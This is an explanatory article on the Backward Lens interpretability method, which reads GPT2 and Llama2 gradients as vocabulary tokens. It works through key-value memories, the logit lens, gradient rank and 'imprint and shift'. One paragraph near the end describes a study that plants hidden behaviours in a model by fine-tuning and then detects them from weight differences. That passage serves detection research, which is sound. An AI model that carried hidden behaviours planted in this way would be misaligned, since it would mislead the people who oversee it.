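# Backward Lens: projecting language-model gradients into vocabulary space

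## Background: MLP layers, backpropagation and the logit lens

Backward Lens is a method for reading a language model's gradients as words. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error would rise if each weight increased. The gradient for a single weight matrix in a mid-sized model contains millions of numbers, and a person can't interpret any of them on its own.

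Shahar Katz, Yonatan Belinkov, Mor Geva and Lior Wolf, of the Technion and Tel Aviv University, introduced the method in *Backward Lens* (2024). In one example, GPT2-medium, a model with 24 layers and about 330 million weights, completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona". They take a single training step towards "Paris" and examine how that step changes the weights and whether a person can read the change as words. They conclude that much of it is readable, at least in the later layers, and that it follows a pattern they call "imprint and shift".

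Katz and colleagues posted *Backward Lens* as a preprint in February 2024 and presented it that November in Miami at EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference, where it won a Best Paper Award. The published abstract links to public code.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

GPT2 is a transformer, a stack of near-identical blocks. At each token position the model keeps a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its own output to it. After the last block, the unembedding matrix $D$ turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. (Katz and colleagues call $D$ the decoding matrix.)

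Each block contains two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions. The MLP layer processes each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(x\,FF_1)\,FF_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position. The matrix $FF_1$ expands it from $d$ numbers to $d_m$, typically four times as many. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers roughly alone and pushes negative ones to about zero, and $FF_2$ brings the result back to $d$ numbers. In GPT2-medium $d$ is 1,024 and $d_m$ is 4,096. Leaving out constant terms, the same calculation is a sum over the $d_m$ hidden units, or neurons:

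$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot FF_1[j])\; FF_2[j]$$

Neuron $j$ has two vectors of model width, one in each matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed treating the first as a key and the second as a value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream.

To see what the keys match, they sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and between 65 and 80 per cent of the passages fitted at least one pattern. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

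Many newer models also multiply the input by a second matrix, the gate, and combine the two results to get the neuron's coefficient before applying $FF_2$. Llama2-7B, which Katz and colleagues also test, is one of these models, so the formula above fits it only loosely. The values work as before, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the key-value view to gated models such as Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On a standard set of tests, the models' own neurons were about as interpretable as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler features.

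This support is weaker than it sounds. One test checks whether a few neurons or features are enough to detect a property such as sentiment. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.827 and the autoencoder scored 0.846, but a transformer with random weights scored 0.798.

Katz and colleagues leave attention layers aside and cite a growing consensus that models store information mainly in MLP layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) provide part of the evidence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, on 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

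That tracing experiment is about recall, though, and does not rule out that a training step could store a new fact in a different place from where the model looks up existing ones. Katz and Wolf (2025) have since studied the backward pass of attention layers too.

### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix has one job in normal use, which is to read the residual stream at the very top. The logit lens applies the same reading to a vector from anywhere else in the model:

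$$\text{LL}(x) = \text{Softmax}(\ln_f(x)\,D)$$

The term $\ln_f$ is the model's final normalisation, which recentres and rescales the vector. Each column of $D$ is the output embedding of one vocabulary token. Multiplying by $D$ gives every token a score, which is high when the token's embedding points in much the same direction as the vector. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities without changing their order.

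Katz and colleagues credit the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that hidden states from the middle of a model give sensible next-token guesses when read this way. A matrix fitted to the output of layer 24 might not work on the output of layer 10, but it's plausible that it would, because all layers add to one running vector, the residual stream, and so have some reason to share a coordinate system.

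The logit lens gives clearer results for later layers than for early ones. Other researchers have trained extra transformations to narrow this gap, but Katz and colleagues chose not to use them. The lens also produces a full ranking for any vector, even one that carries no information, so a striking word at the top is weak evidence by itself. Flipping a vector's sign roughly reverses the ranking, which matters a great deal for gradients but hardly at all for hidden states.

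The logit lens can project weights as well as hidden states, since each neuron's $FF_2$ vector has the same width as the residual stream. Geva and colleagues multiplied every value vector in their model by the output embeddings (without the normalisation step) and took the top token. They compared this token with the next word in the passage that most activated the neuron's key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. They suggest that the lower layers may not work in the same space as the output embeddings.

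In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva and three co-authors described each MLP output as an update to a running distribution over the vocabulary. The update is made up of contributions from single value vectors, which often promote a recognisable concept. They used this to cut the toxicity of GPT2's text by almost half, which is better evidence than interpreting the vectors alone because it changed what the model wrote.

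All of this concerns the forward pass, the ordinary run from input to prediction, or weights that are standing still.

### Backpropagation through one matrix

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is. Let $t$ be the target token, the one the training step tries to make the model predict, and let $\hat{p}$ be the model's probabilities. The usual loss is

$$L = -\log \hat{p}[t]$$

The loss is about 4.6 if "Paris" has probability 0.01, about 0.7 if it has probability 0.5, and zero if it has probability 1. Backpropagation computes the derivative of $L$ with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the input.

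Take one matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ of $m$ numbers into an output $z = xW$ of $n$ numbers. By the time the backward pass reaches $W$, it has already computed

$$\delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z},$$

the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the output. This is the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP. The name describes how the backward pass obtains it: it takes the error vector from the layer above and multiplies it by that layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. If the layer above is a plain matrix, this comes to $\delta^{l} = \delta^{l+1}(W^{l+1})^\top$. Katz and colleagues liken the VJP to a hidden state of the backward pass, and the comparison is what suggests putting it through the logit lens.

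At the top, where $z$ is the list of token scores, the VJP's entry for each token is that token's probability, except that the target's entry is its probability minus one, which makes it the only negative entry. For example, if the vocabulary holds only "Barcelona", "Madrid" and "Paris", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is "Paris", then $\delta = (0.7,\ 0.2,\ -0.9)$.

The gradient of $W$ now follows in one step. The weight $W_{ik}$ affects only the output number $z_k$, and does so in proportion to $x_i$, so its derivative is $x_i\delta_k$. Collecting these into a matrix gives the outer product of the input and the VJP:

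$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^\top \delta$$

It has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, like $W$ itself. (Katz and colleagues print the shape the other way round.) With made-up numbers, $x = (2,\ 0,\ -1)$ and $\delta = (0.5,\ -0.3)$ give

$$x^\top\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the gradient matrix from one token is a multiple of $\delta$, and every column is a multiple of $x$. For an MLP matrix in GPT2-medium, this gradient has about 4.2 million entries, but $x$ and $\delta$, which together have only 5,120, determine it completely. For a prompt with several tokens, the gradient is a sum of outer products of $x$ and $\delta$, one per token.

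Textbooks usually subtract the gradient times a positive learning rate. Katz and colleagues instead write the update as an addition, $W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$, with a negative learning rate $\eta$. The two forms are equivalent, and both add a negative multiple of the gradient to the weights. In the example above, a step with $\eta = -0.1$ changes the output for the same $x$ by $(-0.25,\ 0.15)$, which points in the opposite direction to $\delta$.

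### Model editing and CounterFact

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question, such as "Paris" instead of "Barcelona", ideally without changing unrelated answers. Preserving the unrelated answers is the hard part, because almost any method can force one new answer if damage to everything else is allowed.

Katz and colleagues take their prompts and targets from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test for such damage. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a prompt with a false new answer, for instance that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The answers are false because a model may already have partly learned a true fact, so getting it to produce that fact would prove little.

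A record also includes paraphrases of the prompt, which should produce the new answer after the edit, and neighbouring prompts, which should keep the old answer. The neighbouring prompts contain the same question about other subjects for which the old answer is true. In the Curie example, these would be other physicists, whom the model should still call physicists after the edit.

Meng and colleagues score an edit by how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, both on the prompt and on its paraphrases. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, they count how often the old answer stays more probable. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on one layer of GPT-2 XL for each new fact, the edit succeeded on 100 per cent of prompts and 87.9 per cent of paraphrases. But the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1 to 40.4, because the new answer had also become more probable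 for subjects unrelated to the edit. Success on the prompt is a fairly low bar, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's top prediction.

### An earlier attempt to read gradients

In 2023 Robert Krzyzanowski tried another way of interpreting gradients. His Alignment Forum post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, describes 3-layer models with 12.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. Changes summed over a batch of 20 examples showed no discernible relation to the text, so he had to record separately how each training example changed every weight outside the embeddings, which took 882 gigabytes. He then kept the largest changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them. He later sought funding for larger runs in *Scaling Training Process Transparency*.

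The method linked one neuron in the last layer to "war". Switching that neuron off changed the prediction in 130 of the 232 sampled cases where the model predicted "war" with or without the neuron. The link was far from exclusive, since predictions of "film" and "song" changed about as often. In total, the method tied 23 neurons to particular words, about 2 per cent of the MLP neurons, and none were in the early layers.

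Katz and colleagues write that, as far as they know, theirs is the first work to project a language model's gradients onto the vocabulary. The 2023 experiments do not contradict this claim, because Krzyzanowski linked weight changes to words by counting words in the training text. That method requires a full record of training and many examples per neuron, while a projection needs only the gradient from one prompt and the model's unembedding matrix.

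## How a gradient is turned into tokens

### One pair of vectors per prompt token

GPT2 splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens ("L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for"), so the gradient of an MLP matrix $W$ is a sum of six outer products. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. One outer product has rank 1, because all its rows are multiples of the same $\delta_i$. In the sum, every row is a weighted combination of $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, so the rank can't exceed $n$. The matrix for the Messi prompt therefore has rank at most six, though a matrix of its size could have rank up to 1,024. Earlier work had noticed that gradients from a single input have low rank. Katz and colleagues add a proof for whole prompts and use it to predict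 the rank from the prompt's length.

The rank falls below $n$ if some of the vectors are zero or are linear combinations of the others. In the last MLP layer, every VJP except the final token's is zero, so the gradient has rank 1. The loss depends only on the prediction after the final token, and an earlier token can affect that prediction only if an attention layer moves information from its position to the last one. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer, so that layer's output at an earlier token, such as "Messi", cannot affect the loss.

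To check the lemma, Katz and colleagues drew 100 random prompts and targets from CounterFact and ran one backward pass for each on GPT2 models and Llama2-7B. Outside the last layer, the rank of the $FF_1$ gradient equalled the prompt's length more than 98.5 per cent of the time and was otherwise one or two lower. In the last layer the rank was 1, as predicted.

The upper bound follows from algebra, so the check only adds evidence that the vectors are almost always independent. This is unsurprising for a handful of vectors with a thousand or more dimensions each. The bound matters less in ordinary training, because a large batch can contain more tokens than the matrix has rows, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which changes the rank of the update. For a single prompt and plain gradient descent, though, $n$ pairs of vectors rebuild the gradient exactly.

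### Which half of each pair to read

The logit lens accepts only vectors of model width $d$. In $FF_1$ the input $x_i$ has that width, and the VJP has one number for each of the $d_m$ neurons. In $FF_2$ it is the other way round. Katz and colleagues therefore project the inputs for $FF_1$ and the VJPs for $FF_2$. They call each group a spanning set, because the gradient of any neuron $j$ is a weighted sum of its members:

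$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial FF_1}[j] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i[j]\; x_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial FF_2}[j] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i[j]\; \delta_i$$

The terms $\delta_i[j]$ and $x_i[j]$ are single numbers that set how much of each vector the neuron receives and with which sign. The projection leaves them out. Llama2-7B's gate matrix receives the same input as $FF_1$, so the same spanning set works for both.

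The $FF_2$ reading reveals much more about learning than the $FF_1$ reading. An $FF_1$ input is an ordinary forward-pass vector, which researchers could already read with the logit lens. In layer 14 of GPT2-medium, the input at "plays" gives "football" and "golf", and the input at "for" gives "Team". These words would be the same if the target were "Rome" instead of "Paris", because the model computes the inputs before the target is used. Only the VJPs depend on the target, so the case for reading gradients as words rests mainly on $FF_2$.

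### What the first VJP contains

From the token scores at the last position, the backward pass goes through the unembedding matrix $D$. Writing $e_k$ for the column of $D$ that belongs to token $k$, the result is a vector of model width:

$$g = (\hat p[t]-1)\,e_t + \sum_{k \neq t} \hat p[k]\, e_k$$

The vector $g$ is a weighted sum of token embeddings, equal to the average embedding under the model's current probabilities minus the embedding of the target. If we ignore normalisation and dropout, as Katz and colleagues do, $g$ is the only VJP in the gradient of the last $FF_2$ matrix.

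A vocabulary of three tokens and a model width of two are enough to work through an example. Suppose the target is "Paris":

| Token | Probability | Embedding | Weight in $g$ | Score of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.1 | (1, 0) | −0.9 | −0.78 |
| team | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Barcelona | 0.7 | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.86 |

Adding up the weighted embeddings gives

$$g = -0.9\,(1,0) + 0.7\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(0.6,0.8) = (-0.78,\ 0.86)$$

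Each token's score is the dot product of $g$ with that token's embedding, without the final normalisation. "Paris", the answer the training step is meant to teach, ranks last.

"Paris" comes last because $g$ points in the direction that raises the loss. The step adds a multiple of $-g = (0.78,\ -0.86)$ to $FF_2$. Projecting $-g$ gives scores of 0.78 for "Paris", −0.22 for "team" and −0.86 for "Barcelona", which reverses the ranking. Katz and colleagues therefore read the least probable tokens when they project a VJP, and the most probable ones when they project an $FF_1$ input.

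The target's embedding has the largest single weight in the first VJP, but Backward Lens's description of it as dominant needs qualifying. The weights sum to zero, so the other tokens' weights together are as large as the target's, and if the model is confident in one wrong answer, that answer gets nearly all of their share. If "Barcelona" had a probability of 0.99 and "Paris", the target, had 0.001, their weights would be 0.99 and −0.999. Even at 0.7, "Barcelona" has a larger score in the example than "Paris" in absolute value. The target stands out most when the model is unsure, because the positive weight is then spread over many embeddings that point in different directions.

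Projections of real gradients fit this. When Katz and colleagues edited Llama2-7B to answer "Paris" on the Messi prompt, the most probable token in the later layers' VJPs at "for" was usually "Barcelona", and some layers also had "Argentina" near the top. In GPT2-xl, an edit from "Pokémon" to "music" for "Pikachu is a type of" gave VJPs with "Pokémon" at the top and "music" at the bottom. On average across 100 edits per model, the original answer ranked towards the top in later layers, but not as close to the top as the target was to the bottom. Those averages probably understate the effect for confident factual answers, because the models got about 84 per cent of the prompts wrong, mostly by predicting words such as "a" and "the". It seems best to read both ends of the list, since the bottom shows what the step adds and the top shows what it removes.

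### Six vectors in place of 4,096

If the spanning set is a fair summary, projecting every neuron's gradient separately should turn up nothing new. Katz and colleagues tried this on the $FF_2$ matrix in layer 14 of GPT2-medium, for the edit from "Barcelona" to "Paris". They compared all 4,096 neuron gradients with the six VJPs, using the overlap between their top 100 tokens and the cosine similarity of the vectors. These are the VJPs:

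| Prompt token | Norm of VJP | Least probable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |

("Paris" appears twice because GPT2's vocabulary includes it with and without a leading space.)

The neuron gradients with the largest norms, up to 1.2, were almost identical to the VJP of "for" with its sign flipped, so "Paris" was at the top of their token lists. Gradients with medium norms also resembled the VJP, but had "Paris" at the bottom. The sign depends on whether the neuron's activation on this prompt was positive or negative. The gradients with the smallest norms, around 0.001, gave the same tokens as a vector of zeros.

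So one vector accounts for most of what the large neuron gradients have in common, and reading six vectors takes far less work than reading 4,096. However, the comparison covers only one prompt and one layer. In the table, the VJP at "Messi" is as long as the one at "for", yet its least probable tokens are fragments with no evident link to Paris or football.

The pattern for the target is more consistent across many prompts. In GPT2-xl, the last token's VJP ranked the target among the least probable tokens through most of the layers, and the VJPs of other prompt tokens also generally ranked it low. Katz and colleagues found the same for the last token in GPT2-medium and Llama2-7B, with a decline in the first few layers. This is a strong regularity, given vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens in GPT2 and 32,000 in Llama2. The target wasn't always last, though. In Llama2-7B, an empty token often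 was. "Paris" was second from last on the Messi prompt, and "BBC" was third from last when the edit changed Eddy Cue's employer from Apple.

Some of the decline occurs because many VJPs are close to zero, and the logit lens turns them all into much the same list, with the comma, "the" and "and" at the top and "VIDIA" and "advertisement" at the bottom. The final normalisation probably causes this. It divides a vector by its standard deviation, but GPT2 first adds a small constant (0.00001) to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. For a vector of 1,024 numbers with norm 0.001, the constant is much larger than the variance, so the vector ends up at about a hundredth of its usual size. The normalisation then adds a learned offset, which is the same for every input, so the tokens mostly reflect that offset.

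Katz and colleagues address this by rescaling each vector before applying the lens, a method they call the normalised logit lens. In the Pikachu example, this replaced many unreadable tokens with "music", and in the Messi example, more positions showed words related to Paris. However, rescaling also makes a vector with almost no effect on the weights look as meaningful as a large one, so they colour each cell by the original norm. Rescaling can't help at earlier positions in the last layer, where the VJPs are exactly zero.

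### Do early gradients share the output layer's coordinates?

All these readings compare a VJP with the output embeddings, whatever layer the VJP comes from. This is clearly valid at the top of the model, where $g$ is a sum of those embeddings. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their projections explain early layers poorly, and that it is unclear whether gradients there use the same space or need a further transformation. This gap is serious because in GPT2-xl some of the largest VJPs occur in the initial layers, at the tokens of the subject's name.

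The chain rule shows what plain projection leaves out. The derivation that follows is an extension of Katz and colleagues' account, not one of their results. Take the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and let $J_i$ be the table of how fast each number in the final vector at the last position changes with each number in this earlier vector, on this particular prompt. If $w_k$ is the weight of token $k$ in $g$, the earlier VJP is

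$$\delta_i^{\ell} = g\,J_i^\top = \sum_k w_k\,\big(e_k J_i^\top\big)$$

The weights are the same as at the top, but the backward pass has passed every embedding back through the layers in between. Plain projection compares the result with the original embeddings $e_k$, which amounts to treating $J_i$ as the identity matrix.

At the last position this is partly justified. Because of the residual stream, the Jacobian there is the identity plus a remainder, so the VJP at every earlier layer contains $g$ unchanged as one of its terms. The residual stream connects a position only to itself, so the error signal can reach other positions, such as "Messi", only through attention. This would explain why the last token's VJP ranks the target low most consistently, and perhaps why the VJP at "Messi" reads as fragments. Katz and colleagues attribute the weaker results at other tokens to small norms,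 but that can't be the reason at "Messi".

Researchers at Anthropic proposed a correction of this kind for activations in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer they compute how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final vector at the same position and at later ones, and average the resulting Jacobians over positions and 1,000 text prompts. The average, $\bar J_\ell$, then stands in for all the remaining layers:

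$$\text{JL}(x) = \text{Softmax}(\ln_f(x\bar J_\ell)\,D)$$

Setting $\bar J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues mention the backward lens only as related work "aimed at learning dynamics rather than the contents of the forward pass", and do not apply their correction to it.

The two are still closely related. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) defines the Jacobian lens's vector for a token as the token's output vector multiplied by the transposed average Jacobian. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) calls the same vector, scaled to unit length, a "pullback". These vectors are the terms $e_k J_i^\top$ in the sum above, but with an average Jacobian instead of the prompt's own.

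Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's Jacobian-lens vector with its logit-lens vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two were nearly at right angles in the first third of the model. Their cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by the middle layers and approached 1 in the last few. If the models in *Backward Lens* behave similarly, plain projection is sound in the late layers but compares early VJPs with largely the wrong vectors.

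They may not behave similarly. An independent experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small and medium, and it ranked the model's own next token less highly than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Part of this was to be expected. On Claude, the Jacobian lens is also the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider desirable because they want it to show the intermediate concepts a model computes on the way to an answer. It showed those concepts better than the logit lens on all six of their prompt sets, but the GPT-2 test did not try this. The Jacobian lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to excuse because the method averages over effects on later positions.

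The Jacobian lens doesn't settle what happens in early layers either, since Gurnee and colleagues find its readings noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *R-lens*, an Alignment Forum post, suggests that errors build up as the backward pass goes deeper, and changes the backward pass to limit them. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only from layer 14. The modified lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. The change doesn't carry over directly to training gradients, because the training step puts the unmodified VJP into the weights, however noisy the VJP looks.

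A corrected reading of gradients could take two forms. The first would invert the Jacobian to find which token embeddings an early VJP came from. Inverting the prompt's own Jacobian would only return $g$, which is already known, and the average Jacobian is hard to invert in early layers, where the Jacobian lens's vectors occupy only a small part of the space. The second would treat $-\delta$ as something $FF_2$ writes into the residual stream and multiply it by $\bar J_\ell$ to see which tokens it promotes in later layers. The second seems more useful because it concerns the effect of the update. There appears to be no published test of either on VJPs.

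The nearest evidence comes from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, and read the main directions of the difference as tokens. The paper scored each lens by how highly it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank with all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, which averages Jacobians within clusters of similar activations and modifies the backward pass, did better in all 12 settings and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11.

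These weight differences accumulate over many training steps, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the VJPs of a single prompt. But it shows that correcting for depth can make weight changes easier to read, and that the plain average Jacobian may be too crude for this purpose.

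## What one gradient step writes into an MLP layer

The inputs and VJPs also determine how a training step changes what an MLP layer does. Katz and colleagues call this change "imprint and shift". The imprint is the change to $FF_1$, where each neuron's vector gains or loses copies of the layer's inputs on the prompt. The shift is the change to $FF_2$, which moves the layer's output opposite to the VJP. In later layers, that direction is roughly towards the target token. If an MLP layer is viewed as a key-value memory, the imprint edits the keys and the shift edits the values.

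### Imprint: which neurons respond more

Take one token with MLP input $x$. Let $\delta$ be the VJP at the output of $FF_2$, and $\delta^{\text{pre}}$ the VJP at the output of $FF_1$, before the function $f$. A step with a negative learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\,\delta^{\text{pre}}[j]\,x$ to neuron $j$'s vector in $FF_1$. If the layer runs again on the same input, the neuron's pre-activation (its value before $f$) becomes

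$$x\cdot\big(FF_1[j] + \eta\,\delta^{\text{pre}}[j]\,x\big) = x\cdot FF_1[j] + \eta\,\|x\|^2\,\delta^{\text{pre}}[j]$$

The first term is the old pre-activation. Since $\|x\|^2$ is positive, the sign of $\delta^{\text{pre}}[j]$ alone determines whether the neuron's response to $x$ increases or decreases.

The proof by Katz and colleagues stops here, without saying which neurons go up. One more use of the chain rule gives the answer. A neuron affects the layer's output only through its $FF_2$ vector, so

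$$\delta^{\text{pre}}[j] = f'(a_j)\,\big(FF_2[j]\cdot\delta\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the old pre-activation and $f'$ is the slope of $f$, which is about 1 for an active neuron. Because $\eta$ is negative, the step turns up active neurons whose $FF_2$ vectors point away from $\delta$, and therefore towards the target. It turns down those whose vectors point towards the old answer.

In the earlier three-token example, with "Paris" at (1, 0) and "Barcelona" at (0, 1), the VJP was $(-0.78,\ 0.86)$. Let $x = (1, 2)$, so that $\|x\|^2 = 5$, and let $\eta = -0.1$. An active neuron with the $FF_2$ vector (1, 0) gains 0.39 in pre-activation, and one with (0, 1) loses 0.43. The imprint therefore makes "Paris" more likely even if $FF_2$ is unchanged, because it increases the activation of neurons that already promote "Paris".

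The lemma assumes that $f$ always increases, but GPT2's activation function, GELU, decreases slightly for inputs below about −0.75. This is harmless for a small step because the activation changes by about $\eta\|x\|^2 f'(a_j)^2\,(FF_2[j]\cdot\delta)$, and the squared slope $f'(a_j)^2$ can't be negative.

### Shift: what the neurons add

Let $h_j$ be neuron $j$'s activation, which is entry $j$ of the input to $FF_2$. The step adds $\eta\,h_j\,\delta$ to the neuron's $FF_2$ vector. On the rerun, the layer multiplies that vector by $h_j$ again, and the neuron's contribution to the output becomes

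$$h_j\big(FF_2[j] + \eta\,h_j\,\delta\big) = h_j\,FF_2[j] + \eta\,h_j^2\,\delta$$

The square makes the sign of the activation irrelevant. In the example, a neuron with activation 2 gains $(0.156,\ -0.172)$ in its $FF_2$ vector, and one with activation −2 gains $(-0.156,\ 0.172)$. Multiplied by their activations, both add the same amount to the output:

$$(0.312,\ -0.344)$$

This raises the score of "Paris" by 0.312 and lowers that of "Barcelona" by 0.344. The neuron gradients in GPT2-medium with "Paris" at the top of their token lists and those with it at the bottom therefore moved the output the same way. (GELU never goes below about −0.17, so an activation of −2 could occur only in a gated model such as Llama2.)

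Together, the changes to all neurons move the output by $\eta\|h\|^2\delta$. Neurons that were inactive on the prompt hardly change in either matrix, so a single step mostly modifies neurons that were already active.

This algebra holds for any layer, but the output moves towards the target's embedding only if $-\delta$ resembles that embedding. The projections provide evidence of this resemblance mainly for the last token in later layers.

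### What the edits show

Katz and colleagues illustrate the imprint with the Messi prompt's input at "for", which projects to "Team", but individual neurons vary. One of the largest $FF_1$ gradients had "Football", "Jr" and "Team" at the top, which are words from the inputs at "plays", "Messi" and "for". The step subtracts that mixture from the neuron. Another large gradient had "Jr", "Junior" and "Sr" at the bottom, so the step adds something close to the input at "Messi". "Team" therefore describes only one of the six inputs, and the step adds inputs to some neurons and subtracts them from others.

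The $FF_2$ projections show that the step also subtracts tokens. In Llama2-7B, the Messi edit subtracts "Barcelona" and, in some layers, "Argentina". "Argentina" was the model's second most probable answer, which fits the formula for the first VJP, where every wrong token's weight is its probability. For the Pikachu edit in GPT2-xl, the step subtracts "mammals", "Horses" and "dragons" at the last token in the middle layers, and "Pokémon" replaces them only in the final layers.

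Katz and colleagues conclude from averages over many edits that a step lowers the old answer "in a much smoother manner" than it raises the new one. Subtracting "Barcelona" lowers its score for any input that activates much the same neurons, including prompts for which "Barcelona" is correct. It does not erase a stored record of Messi's club.

To see where the largest updates occur, Katz and colleagues averaged the length of the VJPs over parts of the prompt in GPT2-xl. The VJPs were largest at the subject's tokens, especially the last one, in the early layers, and at the prompt's final token from about the second quarter of the layers to the middle. Most others were close to zero. When they edited the completion of "Ipod Nano, developed by" from "Apple" to "BMW", the largest VJPs were at "Pod". They suggest that such updates change the information that attention later carries from the subject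 to the end of the prompt.

The last subject token is also where Meng and colleagues found that MLP outputs matter most for recalling a fact. This agreement partly answers the objection that recall and learning might use different places. However, VJP length is an imperfect measure of how much the weights change. One token's update has size $\|x\|\,\|\delta\|$, and Katz and colleagues found no correlation between the two lengths, so a map of actual weight changes could look different. Projections also explain early layers poorly, so much of the update may occur where nobody has shown that the output moves towards the target's embedding.

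### Which premises matter

The lemma reruns the layer on the same inputs. If the step also updates earlier layers, those inputs change a little, which doesn't matter when the step is small. A different prompt matters more. If it produces activations $h'$, the output of $FF_2$ changes by

$$\eta\,(h'\cdot h)\,\delta$$

Suppose a prompt about another footballer produces an activation vector of the same length as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it. The layer's output for that prompt then moves 80 per cent as far towards "Paris" as it does for the original. The lemma guarantees the change on the edited prompt, but the size of the change on other prompts depends on how much their activations overlap with the original.

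The proof also changes only one matrix at a time. If both change, there is an extra term equal to the change in activation times the change in the $FF_2$ vector. With the numbers above, for a neuron with activation 2 and $FF_2$ vector (1, 0), this term is about $(0.06,\ -0.07)$, compared with $(0.70,\ -0.34)$ for the two separate effects combined. The term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it is a minor problem for small steps, but a single step large enough to change the model's answer may be too large to ignore it.

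With several tokens, the output at position $k$ moves by $\eta\sum_i (h_k\cdot h_i)\,\delta_i$. The proof keeps only the term where $i = k$, but the cross-token terms may not be negligible. On the Messi prompt, for instance, if the activations at "Messi" and "for" overlap, the change at "for" would include some of the unreadable fragments from the VJP at "Messi". Katz and colleagues don't measure this overlap, but they report that the projected neuron gradients correlate with only one or two members of the spanning set, which suggests limited mixing in that example. The last layer doesn't have this problem because only one VJP there is nonzero.

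Leaving out layer normalisation does not affect the lemma, which concerns only each matrix's input and output, but it does change the VJP. The backward pass goes through the final normalisation before it reaches the last MLP layer, so the VJP there is the weighted sum of embeddings, rescaled and without its component along the current hidden state.

Katz and colleagues also leave out bias vectors, the constants that GPT2 adds after each matrix. A step that trains the $FF_2$ bias moves it by $\eta\sum_i\delta_i$. This changes the output by the same amount on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to Messi.

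Plain gradient descent is a more serious restriction, because large language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser. Adam leaves the VJPs alone, but on its first step its rescaling reduces the gradient to little more than its signs, which can raise the rank:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

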